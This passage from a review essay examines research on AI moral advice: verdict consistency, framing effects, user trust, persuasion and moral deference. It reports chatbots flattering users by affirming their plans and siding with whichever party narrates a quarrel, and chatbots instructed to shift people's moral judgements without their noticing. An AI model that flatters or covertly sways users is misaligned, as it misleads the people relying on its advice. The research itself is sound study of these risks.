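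The relevant facts are harder to pick out in real requests for advice than in ready-made cases, where someone has already selected them. According to MINT Lab's *Language Model Moral Competence*, the models that Kilov and colleagues tested generally did better than non-experts on ready-made cases, but several did worse when the relevant facts were buried among irrelevant ones, as they usually are when someone describes a quarrel with a sister.

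### Accuracy against agreement

Suppose that the benchmark is an expert panel and that every case has a yes-or-no answer. Let *d* be the share of cases in which the experts and the majority of the public disagree, *a* an adviser's accuracy, and *g* the share of cases in which the adviser agrees with the public. Where the experts and the public agree, the adviser's verdict matches both of them or neither. Where they disagree, it matches exactly one. The most that *a* and *g* can add up to is therefore

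*a* + *g* ≤ 2(1 − *d*) + *d* = 2 − *d*.

An adviser reaches this limit by giving the shared verdict whenever the experts and the public agree. Accuracy and agreement with the public can differ only because of the disputed cases, so the gap between them is at most *d*. If the experts and the public disagree about 5% of cases, a perfectly accurate adviser also agrees with the public 95% of the time, and researchers would struggle to tell whether people were responding to accuracy or to agreement. If they disagree about 40%, a perfectly accurate adviser contradicts the majority in two cases out of five.

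Inconsistency also limits accuracy. When two versions of a case differ only in an irrelevant detail, the correct verdict is the same for both under any sensible benchmark, so an adviser who gives different verdicts must be wrong about at least one. If an adviser gives inconsistent verdicts on a share *i* of such pairs, accuracy across the pairs can be at most 1 − *i*/2. Testers can therefore calculate a minimum error rate without knowing which verdicts are right. However, consistency does not guarantee accuracy, since an adviser can give the same wrong verdict on both versions of every case.

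An invented example shows how one adviser can score higher than another on one of these measures and lower on a different one. It has ten cases in five matched pairs. The experts say "act" in both cases of pairs 1 and 2 and "refrain" in the other six cases. The public always says "refrain", so *d* is 0.4 and the limit is 1.6. Adviser A always says "refrain". Adviser B follows the experts except in one case of pair 5, where it says "act".

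| | Accuracy | Consistency | Agreement with the public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adviser A | 6/10 | 5/5 | 10/10 |
| Adviser B | 9/10 | 4/5 | 5/10 |

Adviser A agrees with everyone and is always consistent, but it is wrong in every case where the experts think the public is mistaken. If people trust an adviser mainly for agreeing with them, they will prefer Adviser A, and so would a tester who measured only consistency.

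Adviser B would be consistent if it gave the same answer in both cases of pair 5. Answering "refrain" in both would make it fully accurate and raise its agreement with the public to 6/10. Answering "act" in both would make it just as consistent, but lower its accuracy to 8/10 and its agreement to 4/10. Developers who reward only consistency can't tell which of these they will get.

### Do people trust consistent advisers more?

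In two experiments, with 189 and 377 UK residents, Myers and Everett tested how consistency affects stated trust. Participants knew the advisers only by letter and rated their trustworthiness before learning that any of them might be artificial, so the results are about moral advisers in general.

The smaller experiment used the crying baby dilemma. After the original case, participants read a version in which David would smother the baby with a pillow instead of his hand, and another in which 100 people were hiding instead of five. All three advisers opposed the killing in the original case. One never changed its view, one endorsed the killing when it would save 100 people, and one endorsed it when David would use a pillow. Myers and Everett had predicted that participants would most trust the adviser who responded to the number of lives. Instead, participants had the most trust in the adviser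 who never changed its view and the least in the one swayed by the pillow. The differences were large (η²p = 0.34).

Myers and Everett point out two weaknesses in this experiment. Most participants thought the killing was wrong even if it would save 100 people, so they may not have seen the larger number as a good reason to change. Also, the only adviser who never changed was the only one who never endorsed a killing.

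The larger experiment addressed both. In its scenario, an armed man has planted explosives at a small company and tells an employee, James, that he will cancel the explosion if James kills a colleague at random. In one variant, the employee is called Julie instead. In the other, the company is much larger and the killing would save about 1,000 people instead of five. Myers and Everett also added an adviser who always endorses the killing.

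| Adviser | James, 5 saved | Julie, 5 saved | James, about 1,000 saved | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always rule-based | Don't kill | Don't kill | Don't kill | Highest |
| Always utilitarian | Kill | Kill | Kill | Middle |
| Changes for the larger number | Don't kill | Don't kill | Kill | Middle |
| Changes for Julie | Don't kill | Kill | Don't kill | Lowest |

The two advisers in the middle did not differ significantly in how trustworthy participants thought them (*p* = .125) or in how willing participants were to trust them on other issues (*p* = .068).

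Myers and Everett conclude that people trust consistent advisers more than advisers who change their minds, even for good reasons. Their data support a narrower claim, that arbitrary changes of mind reduce trust in an adviser. If consistency means giving the same verdict when only irrelevant details change, then three of the four advisers are consistent. The fourth thinks that Julie may kill but James may not, and participants trusted it least, even though they agreed least with the adviser who always endorsed the killing.

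The evidence that people trust advisers more for never changing their advice is much weaker. Participants did trust the adviser who always refused more than the one who changed for the larger number, but the latter also endorsed a killing, which itself lowers trust. They did not reliably trust the consistent utilitarian more than the adviser who changed. In defence of Myers and Everett, the utilitarian endorsed three killings and the other adviser only one, so its consistency may have offset some of the trust it lost by endorsing more killings. The experiment cannot show whether it did, because making an adviser more consistent also changed how many killings it endorsed.

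It is also doubtful that participants thought, as Myers and Everett suggest, that the larger number justified the change. The adviser who always refused and the one who changed for the larger number gave different advice only about killing to save 1,000 people. Participants agreed with the two about equally overall (*p* = .574), which implies that opinion on that killing was almost evenly divided. A better test would use a change that nearly everyone thinks should reverse the verdict, such as the surprise party. People would probably think an adviser obtuse if it still condemned the deception, even though its advice was consistent.

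After rating the advisers, participants guessed which was most likely to be an AI. In the larger experiment, nearly half chose the consistent utilitarian, about twice the share expected by chance. In the smaller experiment, which had no such adviser, participants most often chose the one swayed by the pillow. People can apparently imagine an erratic machine, but they more readily imagine a rigidly utilitarian one. Myers and Everett infer that people do not distrust moral machines for being inconsistent.

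### How consistent chatbots are

Perhaps people should worry more about inconsistency. In *Large language models amplify human biases in moral decision-making*, the psychologists Vanessa Cheung, Maximilian Maier and Falk Lieder put 22 dilemmas to four language models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5, and to a representative sample of 285 Americans. According to Dolan's *New research reveals hidden biases in AI’s moral advice* (2025), the models preferred doing nothing whether or not acting would break a moral rule. According to 404 Media's *Fine-Tuning LLMs For ‘Good’ Behavior Makes Them More Likely To Say No*, the models chose the altruistic option about half the time when it required action, such as quitting a job, and 99.25% of the time when it only required carrying on as before. People chose it about half the time in both situations.

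The models also tended to answer "no" whatever the question was. Cheung and colleagues took everyday conflicts from the Reddit forum "Am I the Asshole?" and asked about each choice in two opposite ways, for example whether it would be wrong to do something and whether it would be wrong not to. On average, people's answers differed by 4.6 percentage points between the two wordings, and the models' by 9.8 to 33.7. Such a model's advice depends on how the user words the question. The laptop seller may get a "no" both when she asks whether she should sell to the stranger and when she asks whether she should keep her word to her uncle.

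These biases seem to come from the training that turns a language model into a chatbot. Cheung and colleagues compared versions of Llama 3.1 and found strong biases in the chatbot version but not in the version trained only to predict text. This comparison covers only one family of models, but the result has a plausible explanation. Developers train chatbots partly on people's ratings of their answers, and someone rating a single answer can't tell that a different wording of the question would have produced the opposite advice.

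An AI model can give different answers to the same moral question. In *Does a Smarter ChatGPT Become More Utilitarian?*, researchers asked GPT-4o 1,000 times whether to pull the lever in the trolley problem, which diverts a runaway trolley so that it kills one person instead of several. It said yes 41.5% of the time and no 30.7% of the time, and mostly avoided a clear answer in the rest. At those rates, two people asking separately would have about a one in four chance of one getting a "yes" and the other a "no". OpenAI's o1-mini, which reasons before it answers, said yes 99.2% of the time. Its answers varied more when the question was whether to push a man off a footbridge to stop the trolley. It said yes 40.1% of the time and no 19.4% of the time, and refused to respond 33.1% of the time.

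All of these models date from 2024. In *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026) tested somewhat newer ones, including GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, on 2,939 dilemmas from the same Reddit forum. They made small changes to each story and checked whether the models still blamed the same people. Trivial edits, such as a different location or an extra irrelevant sentence, changed 7.5% of verdicts. That is little more than noise, since the models changed between 4% and 13% of their verdicts when they judged the same text again. Retelling the story from another point of view, such as the third person, changed 24.3%.

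If the point of view is morally irrelevant, at least one of the two verdicts was wrong each time the verdict changed. By the limit above, at least 12% of the verdicts across all such pairs are then wrong, whatever the right ones are. Some of the changes may be excusable, since a story told by an interested party may deserve more suspicion than a neutral report, but both versions described the same conflict.

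How the question was asked mattered even more. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva compared asking for a verdict before an explanation, asking for the explanation first, and moving the instructions to a separate message. Only 35.7% of verdicts were the same under all the arrangements. *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements* found that verdicts can also change when the options are labelled "(A)" and "(B)" instead of "Case 1" and "Case 2".

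Some of van Nuenen and Sachdeva's edits added a sentence meant to sway the models. The models assigned the narrator more blame when she wrote that most people thought she had overreacted. They often did the same when she defended herself by writing that she didn't think she had done anything wrong.

More recent models do better on simple rewording. Madur (2026), in *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?*, gave GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and three other models ten pairs of cases that differed only in wording, and each model gave matching verdicts on nine or ten pairs. Another ten cases came in three versions with different demographic details, such as a person's nationality, age or criminal record. Claude and Gemini 3 Flash each changed their verdict in one of the ten cases. GPT-5.5 did so in two and DeepSeek-V3.1 in three, but both dropped to one when they reasoned before answering.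 Madur wrote the cases without having experts check them, and with only ten of each kind, the true rates could be quite different.

Consistent models can still contradict each other. The five models gave the same verdict in 79 of Madur's 100 scenarios when they answered immediately. In the other 21, they agreed no more than chance would predict, so the advice people get in such cases depends on which company's chatbot they use. Philosophers also dispute most of those 21 cases.

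*Incoherent by Design?* (Nokhiz, Ruwanpathirana and Nissenbaum, 2026) reports the highest figure, with contradictions in up to 78% of comparisons even when a model was told to reason within a single ethical theory. The study translated each answer into statements of formal logic, such as "lying is forbidden", and looked for statements that could not all be true. This is a stricter test than comparing verdicts, because a model can give the same verdict twice for incompatible reasons. But 78% was the worst result for any combination of theory and scenario, and some combinations produced almost no contradictions. The three models tested were also small ones that few people would consult. The questions raised slightly different moral tensions, so some differences between the answers may have been justified.

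### Training for consistency

Developers can make a model more consistent without improving its moral judgement. In *Consistency Is Not Validity*, De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet (2026) tried to improve a small Google model, Gemma-4 4B, by rewarding it for good arguments. They took 156 dilemmas from classic novels and used a logic program to check that no course of action could satisfy both of the conflicting duties. The model wrote eight arguments at a time about a dilemma and judged them in pairs, and the training reinforced the arguments that won.

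The model was more consistent after training. In ambiguous cases, swapping the order of the two options changed 6.6% of its verdicts, down from 14.3%. It also hedged less, with indirect advice falling from 25.5% to 6.2% of its answers. But its accuracy in picking the moral of a fable from five options, a task with an accepted answer, fell from 56.5% to 53.4%.

The training also left one kind of inconsistency almost unchanged. When the researchers presented the same conflict from each side, the model supported whoever was telling the story in 45.3% of cases before training and 44.0% afterwards. This is a form of sycophancy, and it means that both parties to a quarrel could consult the model and each come away believing they were right. A model can therefore improve on one kind of consistency without improving on another.

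It was also easy to make the model's verdicts steadier under reordering. Without any training, De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues cut the share of verdicts that changed to 2.1% by putting four carefully chosen examples in the prompt. The same examples raised the rate at which the model accepted the user's framing of a problem from 5.2% to 29.0%. The researchers did not measure whether users trust the steadier model more, but if users do, the extra trust would not reflect better judgement.

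### Does a more intelligent machine seem more moral?

Someone who asks a chatbot a single question can hardly check its accuracy or consistency, because she has no benchmark and sees the answer to only one version of her case. In Myers and Everett's experiments, by contrast, participants saw each adviser's verdicts on all the versions side by side. A real user may notice a glaring fault like the bad AdviceAI's potted plants, but otherwise she has to rely on other signs, such as whether she already agrees with the advice and how intelligent the system seems.

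Myers and Everett (2026), in *Is an Intelligent Machine a Moral Machine?*, ask whether people expect a more intelligent machine to be more moral. Psychologists have long found that people judge each other on two main dimensions, roughly how capable and how good they are. These dimensions are distinct, but impressions of one affect the other. Stellar and Willer (2018) found that people rated those who had behaved immorally as less competent, even while saying that moral character should have no bearing on job performance.

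In research by Claessens and Everett on 20 AI systems, people trusted a system more if they thought it performed well, and also if they thought it ethical and sincere. If people also take good performance as a sign that a system is ethical, then performing well raises trust in both ways. But they may not make this inference about machines. In a 2022 study by Koverola and colleagues, people associated superhuman mental ability with immorality when it came from brain-enhancing technology, and they may see a machine's intelligence the same way because it is also artificial.

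Philosophers disagree about whether the inference would be reasonable. Nick Bostrom and Stuart Armstrong defend the orthogonality thesis, the view that a highly intelligent agent can have more or less any goal. Armstrong compares expecting morality from intelligence to wondering how well a chess computer must play before it starts to feed the hungry. Socrates, by contrast, held that no one knowingly does wrong. Some moral realists think that moral truths are facts that a more intelligent agent would find more easily, and that any rational agent who knew them would be motivated to act on them.

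Myers and Everett leave this dispute open. They accept that, among current systems, more capable models tend to agree more with human moral intuitions, but they attribute this largely to deliberate safety training, which developers could reduce under competitive pressure or omit entirely. People who trust a chatbot's moral advice because the chatbot is capable may therefore be roughly right for now, but for the wrong reason. By Jacovi and colleagues' definition, their trust is unwarranted because it would stay the same if a developer removed the training that makes the advice good.

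Even the link between capability and good moral advice depends on the benchmark. It appears when models are judged against human intuition, but *MoReBench*, which judges their reasoning against expert criteria, found almost none. Models' scores on it correlated weakly, between −0.245 and 0.216, with their results in mathematics, programming and general reasoning, and with their popularity on Chatbot Arena, where users vote for the answer they prefer. With so few models, the study could easily have missed a modest link. The popularity result is the most relevant to trust, because it suggests that the chatbots people like best are not especially good at moral reasoning. However, those votes cover every kind of question, and people might choose differently if they compared only moral advice.

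## Whether people follow moral advice from systems they say they distrust

In *ChatGPT's inconsistent moral advice influences users' judgment*, Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2023) tested whether unreliable moral advice sways people. Two weeks after ChatGPT's release in 2022, they asked it whether it is right to sacrifice one person to save five, and its answer changed from one conversation to the next. They kept three answers in favour of the sacrifice and three against. Participants in the United States each read one of the six and then judged a version of the trolley problem that involved either diverting the trolley with a switch or pushing a stranger off a bridge. Some participants knew the advice came from ChatGPT, while others believed it came from a "moral advisor".

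Participants approved of the sacrifice more often after reading advice in favour of it, in both cases and under both labels. In the bridge case, the moral advisor's answer reversed the majority view. The label made no significant difference in the switch case (*p* = .622). In the bridge case, the human label seems to have made the advice somewhat more influential, though the difference just missed statistical significance (*p* = .054). Telling people that a chatbot wrote the advice therefore did little to reduce its influence.

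When Krügel and colleagues asked participants whether they would have made the same judgement without the advice, 80% said yes. Only 67% thought the same of the other participants. But the judgements that participants said they would have made still differed depending on which advice they had read, so some of them must have been wrong. The cadets in *Robots in the moral loop*, who gave their own reasons for agreeing with the robot, may also have underestimated its influence.

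The experiment has three weaknesses. Krügel and colleagues analysed only the 767 of 1,851 recruits who could say correctly both who had advised them and what the advice was. They had planned this from the start, and it makes sense for studying how advice affects people who take it in, but it probably overstates the effect on readers in general. The experiment also had no group without advice, so the result could come from the advice in favour, the advice against, or both. Finally, they did not measure stated trust, so they showed that knowing the source doesn't stop people from following the advice, but not that people follow advice they distrust.

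Ikeda (2024), in *Inconsistent advice by ChatGPT influences decision making in various areas*, addressed two of these gaps in Japan. Participants read advice from GPT-4, labelled as either ChatGPT's or an expert's, and Ikeda compared their answers with those of 111 people who received no advice. The advice shifted answers in the switch case, but not significantly in the bridge case. Ikeda attributes the bridge result to the strong negative feelings that pushing someone arouses, but Krügel's participants presumably had those feelings too, and the advice swayed them. Participants' trust in AI was unrelated to how much the advice influenced them. Those who find decisions hard and tend to reconsider them were more easily influenced, whichever label the advice carried.

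### Trust and influence in the same people

Landes and colleagues measured both stated trust and influence. In their first experiment, participants read advice written by GPT-4o but attributed to either ChatGPT or a philosopher. Their judgements were about 13 points closer to the egoistic end of a 100-point scale after egoistic advice than after altruistic advice, and the label did not significantly change this difference. Participants trusted the philosopher more than the chatbot when the advice was altruistic, but not when it was egoistic.

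However, finding no significant difference is weak evidence that the two advisers were equally influential, because with 189 participants the experiment could have missed a large difference. The estimated difference is about 2 points, with a margin of error of about 11 points either way, nearly as large as the whole effect of the advice.

The second experiment is better evidence, because it had 490 participants and produced much stronger distrust. Participants first judged either the laptop case or one about a used car. They then had three exchanges with the useful or the absurd version of AdviceAI. Finally, they saw the original dilemma again with advice that AdviceAI had supposedly just written. This advice was actually the altruistic or egoistic passage from the first experiment, and both versions used the same passages.

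Participants who had encountered the absurd version of AdviceAI rated it much less trustworthy (η²p = .22) and said they were much less willing to follow its advice (η²p = .23), although they had just followed it. The altruistic and egoistic passages moved judgements about 24 points apart among participants who had encountered the useful version and about 29 points apart among those who had encountered the absurd one. This difference is not significant, and its 95% confidence interval runs from 15 points more influence for the absurd version to 5 points less. Distrust therefore probably reduced the adviser's influence by no more than a fifth, if at all.

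Still, the experiment's design favoured finding an influence. Landes and colleagues chose the two dilemmas because advice labelled as AI had swayed people's answers to them before. It had done so reliably in only three of the original six dilemmas. Reading one sensible piece of advice in the final passage also raised the bad adviser's average quality rating from −33.4 to 0.6, and some participants may have assumed that someone had fixed the fault. The result shows that an adviser's bad record hardly reduces the influence of advice that looks reasonable. This influence has limits, since participants in a third experiment moved away from a recommendation that came with absurd reasons.

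### Larger samples and a staged video call

*What Should (A)I Do?* (Wolff, 2026), a University of Regensburg dissertation, reports four studies that again found AI and human advice about equally influential. The first had 1,168 participants, mostly students, and included a group that received no advice. Rule-based advice raised the odds of a rule-based choice by 75% when it came from an AI and by 78% when it came from a human expert. A 75% increase in the odds would raise a 50% probability of making that choice to about 64%. Utilitarian advice from either source had no reliable effect.

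Another of Wolff's figures shows how modest this influence was overall. Participants chose the recommended option 54.8% of the time when an AI recommended it and 54.1% when a human did. Because the recommendation was random, someone who ignored it would still match it half the time. If advice changes the share of people choosing an option by *δ*, the rate of matching is

½ + *δ*/2,

so *δ* was about 0.10 for the AI and 0.08 for the human. On balance, the advice changed roughly one answer in ten. These figures also include some cases with little moral content, such as whether to take a train or a bus, where people may have had no strong view to give up.

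The second study, with 754 participants, used 20 everyday dilemmas, and the human advice was supposedly the majority opinion in a survey. Both altruistic and egoistic advice influenced participants, whatever the source. The source made a difference only when the dilemma involved a stranger, in which case participants followed altruistic advice more often if it came from humans. Perhaps a duty to strangers seems more real when other people say they recognise it, but a single difference among many comparisons could also be due to chance.

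Attitudes to AI might still matter when human and AI advice conflict. In Wolff's first study, people who were more accepting of AI were no more likely to follow its advice. In the third, participants saw human and AI advice side by side. When the two conflicted, participants favored neither source overall, but those more accepting of AI were more likely to follow the AI. Trust may therefore affect which adviser people listen to more than it affects how a single piece of advice influences them. If so, distrust can keep people from asking a chatbot without protecting those who do ask. This would also fit the finding by Meincke and colleagues that nearly three-quarters of people preferred a human expert before they had seen any advice.

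People may also go along with advice without believing it. *A phenomenon of AI-conformity* (Venerina, Koch and colleagues, 2026) adapted Solomon Asch's experiments, in which people agreed with a group that was obviously wrong. Participants in Moscow judged dilemmas aloud, either in a video call with six actors who all gave the same scripted answer or after hearing a robotic voice that they took for an AI. The supposed AI was about as influential as the group when it justified its answer in a sentence or two, but much less influential when it gave only the answer.

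Participants also recorded their answers privately on a form. In the group with human actors, 56% of the answers they gave aloud differed from what they wrote, compared with 2.6% and 0.8% in the two AI groups. People apparently feel little need to be polite to a machine, and one participant asked, "what is AI going to do to me?" If the AI changed their answers, it probably changed what they thought and not just what they said.

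This study deserves less weight than Wolff's. It had 165 participants in four groups, and the paper is unclear about which choices the advice favored. It describes the scripted answers as rule-based, but participants remembered the machine counting how many people it could save. It also measures conformity as closeness to a control group's answers, even though the scripted answers supposedly contradicted them.

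### A donation that advice did not change

The main evidence on the other side is *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*. Participants entered a real lottery for £97 and decided how much of the prize to give to the Against Malaria Foundation if they won. Before deciding, some discussed the question in a live text chat with ChatGPT-5.5, some discussed it with another participant, and some didn't discuss it. The researchers told participants truthfully whether their adviser was an AI or a person.

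Here people trusted the AI more, rating its trustworthiness at 5.64 out of 7 on average, compared with 4.35 for the human advisers, a large difference (*d* = 0.92). But the human advisers were other survey participants, not philosophers or trained experts. They wrote 64.5 words per conversation, compared with the AI's 525, and were less likely to give facts about the charity or reasons for a recommendation. More than a third of the people they advised did not believe they were talking to a human, but excluding them did not change the main results.

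Average donations were £25.80 after talking to the AI, £28.30 after talking to a person, and £30.40 without advice. None of these differences was statistically significant. The difference between the AI and no advice has a margin of error of nearly £6 either way, so the AI almost certainly did not make people much more generous, but it could have reduced the average donation by as much as £10. It is therefore reasonable to summarize the result as no effect, though the study does not establish that. Participants nevertheless said that the AI had changed their minds slightly more than the human advisers had. They may have overestimated the influence of the advice, unlike Krügel's participants, who underestimated it.

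The conversations suggest that donations hardly moved because participants often received no advice to change their plans. The researchers coded 87% of the AI advisers as affirming the participant's plan and none as challenging it, compared with 47% and 3% of the human advisers. When advisers did name a sum, it averaged £36.70 for the AI and £35.90 for the humans. Yet when the researchers asked the model directly how it would split the money, it allocated all £97 to charity in all 20 attempts.

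### Why the results conflict

The most obvious explanation is real stakes. People may accept advice when they are only moving a slider about someone else's laptop, but resist it when following it would cost them money. However, other experiments with real money have found that advice does influence people. The donation paper cites research by Leib and colleagues (2024), in which advice promoting dishonesty made people more dishonest whether it came from an AI or a human.

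*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) provides a closer comparison. The researchers gave people a £1 bonus and the chance to donate any part of it to Save the Children after a live text conversation. Claude Opus 4.6, instructed to persuade them, raised the average donation by 21.3 pence compared with an unrelated conversation, while professional fundraisers raised it by 6.6 pence. People might guard £97 more carefully than £1, although only lottery winners would have received the £97. About four and a half months later, neither the AI nor the fundraisers had a detectable effect on a new donation decision, so even successful persuasion may not last.

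Conversation does not seem to prevent influence either. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026), 53 people discussed some moral scenarios with a chatbot instructed to shift their judgements and other scenarios with a neutral chatbot. The first chatbot moved their judgements in the intended direction, whether stricter or more lenient, and the effect was larger two weeks later. Persuasion usually fades and the sample was small, so the growth in the effect needs replication. But the immediate effects were large, and participants did not notice the attempt to persuade them.

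A third difference, what the adviser was trying to do, explains the results better.

| Experiment | Format | Money at stake | Recommendation | Effect on participants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Krügel and colleagues | Written | None | For or against the sacrifice | Judgements followed it |
| Landes and colleagues, second experiment | Chat, then written advice | None | Altruistic or egoistic | Judgements followed it |
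| *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* | Live chat | None | Stricter or more lenient | Judgements followed it |
| Hackenburg and colleagues, donations | Live chat | £1 | Donate | Donations rose |
| *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* | Live chat | £97 lottery | Left to the adviser | No clear change |

The last experiment, on donations, was the only one in which the researchers let the adviser decide what to recommend, and the only one in which advice had no clear effect. The others measured how far people move when someone pushes them in a chosen direction. The donation experiment measured what happens when an ordinary chatbot talks to someone who already has a plan, and the chatbot mostly did not push, so the findings can both be true. A direct test would repeat the donation experiment with an adviser instructed to recommend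 £10 to some participants and £80 to others.

The model's generation also matters, mainly because it affects what the model will recommend. The version of ChatGPT that Krügel tested took sides on the trolley problem. *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification* (2025) reports that ChatGPT now reliably recognises the problem and no longer advises for or against the sacrifice. Newer models can still persuade people, as Hackenburg's results with a 2026 model show. Their restraint on the trolley problem is also weak evidence of how they advise on less famous dilemmas, such as one about a promise to an uncle, which are harder for a developer to anticipate.

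People report following AI advice on everyday matters. *Tailored to you* (2026) cites research by Luettgau and colleagues, whose participants talked to an AI for 20 minutes about matters such as health, careers and relationships and later said they had followed its advice. These are real decisions, but the evidence is self-reported, and Krügel's results give some reason to doubt such reports. Some participants may also have followed advice to do what they were going to do anyway.

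### When following is warranted

Suppose the chatbot tells the laptop seller to keep her promise, and she does. Whether she was right to rely on it depends partly on which of them is more reliable. Let *p* be the probability that she judges a yes-or-no case correctly by some benchmark, and *q* the probability that the adviser does, and suppose that their errors are independent. When they disagree, exactly one of them is right, and the probability that it is the adviser is

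*q*(1 − *p*) / [*q*(1 − *p*) + *p*(1 − *q*)].

When a person and an adviser disagree, the adviser is more likely to be right than wrong only if it is more accurate overall than the person. If the person is right 70% of the time and the adviser 90%, the adviser is right in 79% of their disagreements. If the adviser is right only half the time, it is right in 30% of them.

Half of the advice in Krügel's study supported the sacrifice and half opposed it, so someone who always followed it would have been right about half the time, whichever answer is correct. In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024), people tried to tell enemy fighters from civilians in a simulation and changed their identifications when a robot disagreed with them at random. The random disagreement contained no information, so anyone who had been doing better than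 chance should have ignored it.

But people can also follow advice because of the reasons in it, and then the adviser's record matters much less, since an unreliable source can still give a good argument. Participants who had met the absurd AdviceAI could have been right to follow its last piece of advice if they saw for themselves why a promise to an uncle matters. If they followed it only because AdviceAI recommended it, they were relying on an adviser they had good reason to doubt.

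Philosophers call adopting a moral view in this way moral deference, and many think it is wrong even when the adviser is reliable. People don't usually object to taking a physicist's word that there are more than four phases of matter, but as Landes and colleagues point out, it seems odd to believe that eating meat is wrong solely because a friend, a priest or an ethics professor says so. They summarise several explanations of why it seems odd.

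Alison Hills's explanation is based on understanding. Someone who understands why an act is wrong can explain it and recognise the same reason in a different case. Suppose the seller keeps her promise only because the chatbot told her to. The next week, she is invited to something better on the evening she has agreed to help a friend move house. If she never understood why it would have been wrong to let her uncle down, the chatbot's correct answer about the laptop doesn't help her here, and she has to ask again.

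Robert Howell objects that someone who defers to moral advice can do what an honest person would do without being honest. On his view, a good person does the right thing and is moved by what makes it right. If a woman gave her uncle a laptop because a chatbot said she should, he would probably be glad to get it, but less glad to learn that she had felt nothing either way until she read the chatbot's answer.

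Shannon Vallor worries that people who hand over their moral decisions may gradually lose the skill of moral judgement through lack of practice. Researchers could test this prediction, unlike the objections from understanding and virtue, but none of the experiments above measures how well people judge on their own after months of taking advice. The argument relies on an analogy with other skills that people have lost to machines, and there is not yet much evidence for it.

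The most natural reply is that people rightly lean on others. Someone who knows she becomes unreasonable whenever her sister is involved is right to ask a wiser friend and, if they disagree, to doubt her own judgement. Landes and colleagues criticise deference but agree that moral advice must have some place in life, or there would be no point in asking friends about hard situations or listening to a sermon. Deference can also be partial. The person who asked may treat her friend's opinion as one reason among several, and it may prompt her to look for the reasons that the friend saw and she missed.

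Another reply is that moral decisions affect other people. The uncle gains nothing from his niece's moral development if she breaks her promise while learning. When much is at stake and an adviser is more reliable, insisting on one's own judgement puts others at greater risk for the sake of one's own moral development. Some supporters of artificial moral advisers, such as Savulescu and Maslen, care most about better decisions and so see deference to a morally superior adviser as an advantage.

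This reply is strong in urgent cases, but it depends on knowing that the adviser is more reliable. People judge a friend's wisdom from years of seeing how she treats others. They have much less evidence about a chatbot, and they may not notice when it misleads them. In the political conversations that Hackenburg and colleagues studied, the share of false claims was almost unrelated to whether people thought the chatbot had made things up (*r* = 0.05). Moral errors are harder to notice, because even experts disagree about which verdicts are wrong.

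Landes and colleagues add that deferring to a language model is especially inappropriate because it produces likely words without any concern for truth. This seems less convincing. A thermometer has no concern for truth either, but people are right to believe it because it is accurate and someone has checked. Most moral AI advisers have not been checked for accuracy, which is a better reason for caution than their lack of motives.

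### What a designer should conclude

The experiments suggest that higher trust ratings may have little effect on how far people follow a system's advice once they have read it. Higher ratings might still bring in more users, since people who distrust AI may not ask it for advice. The system would then influence more people, so its designers would need to be confident that its advice is good.

Low ratings do not protect users from bad advice either. A company cannot assume that a warning label or a reputation for mistakes will make users discount bad advice, so the company has to find it before release. Krügel and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about transparency. They would prefer that chatbots decline moral questions, or at least give arguments on both sides with a caveat. But they doubt that a chatbot would recognise every moral question, so they also want people to learn habits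 such as asking for the opposing arguments.

If the critics of deference are right, greater trust is the wrong goal whenever it leads users to accept more verdicts on the system's word. A designer who agrees with Hills would want the seller to be able to explain why the promise matters and to handle the friend's move without help. After users discuss one case with the chatbot, the designer could measure success by giving them a new case with the same moral structure and no chatbot, and checking whether they judge it better than people who received no advice. To test Vallor's prediction, the designer would have to repeat this over months of use.

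Defenders of deference can accept a designer's wish for more trust if there is evidence that the system is more reliable than its users on a particular kind of question. Landes and colleagues note that some scholars think AI advisers suit areas with agreed ethical guidelines, such as medicine, better than everyday life. If so, an adviser could deserve deference about patient confidentiality but not about a quarrel between sisters, and a single trust score for the whole system would be a poor target.

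Neither view supports raising trust by agreeing with users. In the donation experiment, people who felt the AI had supported their original plan also tended to rate it as more trustworthy and less manipulative. The link with trust was weak (*r* = 0.22), so perceived agreement accounts for about a twentieth of the variation in trust ratings. But a designer who rewards a model for high ratings will also reward agreement, and users will learn nothing from an adviser that approves of whatever they have already decided.

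## Whether explanations and transparency raise trust

Designers can try to earn trust through transparency instead of flattery. But "transparency" covers at least five things: disclosing that the adviser is an AI, giving reasons for a verdict, stating how uncertain the verdict is, publishing the values the developer trained the system on, and revealing the process that produced the answer. A chatbot can offer any of these without the others, and they justify different beliefs.

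| Kind of transparency | What she sees | What it could justify her in believing |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | "An AI wrote this advice" | That whatever she knows about the reliability of such systems applies here |
| Reasons | "You gave your uncle your word" | That she ought to keep the promise, if she can see that the reason is a good one |
| Uncertainty | "I am about 70% sure" | How much weight the verdict deserves, if someone has checked such estimates against a benchmark |
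| Published values | A document that tells the system to value honesty | What the developer was aiming for |
| Process | A record of what led to the verdict | Whether the promise, or something else such as her tone, produced the verdict |

She can weigh a reason herself, even if she knows nothing about its source. Everything else in the table is evidence about the adviser, which helps her only if she can connect it to how good the advice is likely to be.

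Disclosing that advice comes from an AI is the easiest form of transparency to provide, and people need it because they cannot always recognise a machine's advice. ISPR's *People struggle to distinguish human and AI ethical advice, trust both* (2026) summarises Wharton School research in which people struggled to tell AI ethical advice from human advice. Aharoni's participants did better, but they relied largely on word choice and length, which a developer can change. However, disclosure gives little protection against bad advice, since the AI label hardly reduced the advice's influence in most of the experiments.

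### Good reasons, no reasons and absurd reasons

Someone who acts on a reason she understands is not deferring, so critics of moral deference should welcome reasons. In a third experiment, Landes and colleagues tested whether it is the reasons in a chatbot's advice that persuade people. The 663 UK participants judged a dilemma, chatted with the useful version of AdviceAI, and then saw the dilemma again with advice that AdviceAI had supposedly just written. The advice always favoured the egoistic option, such as selling the laptop to the stranger, and only the justification differed.

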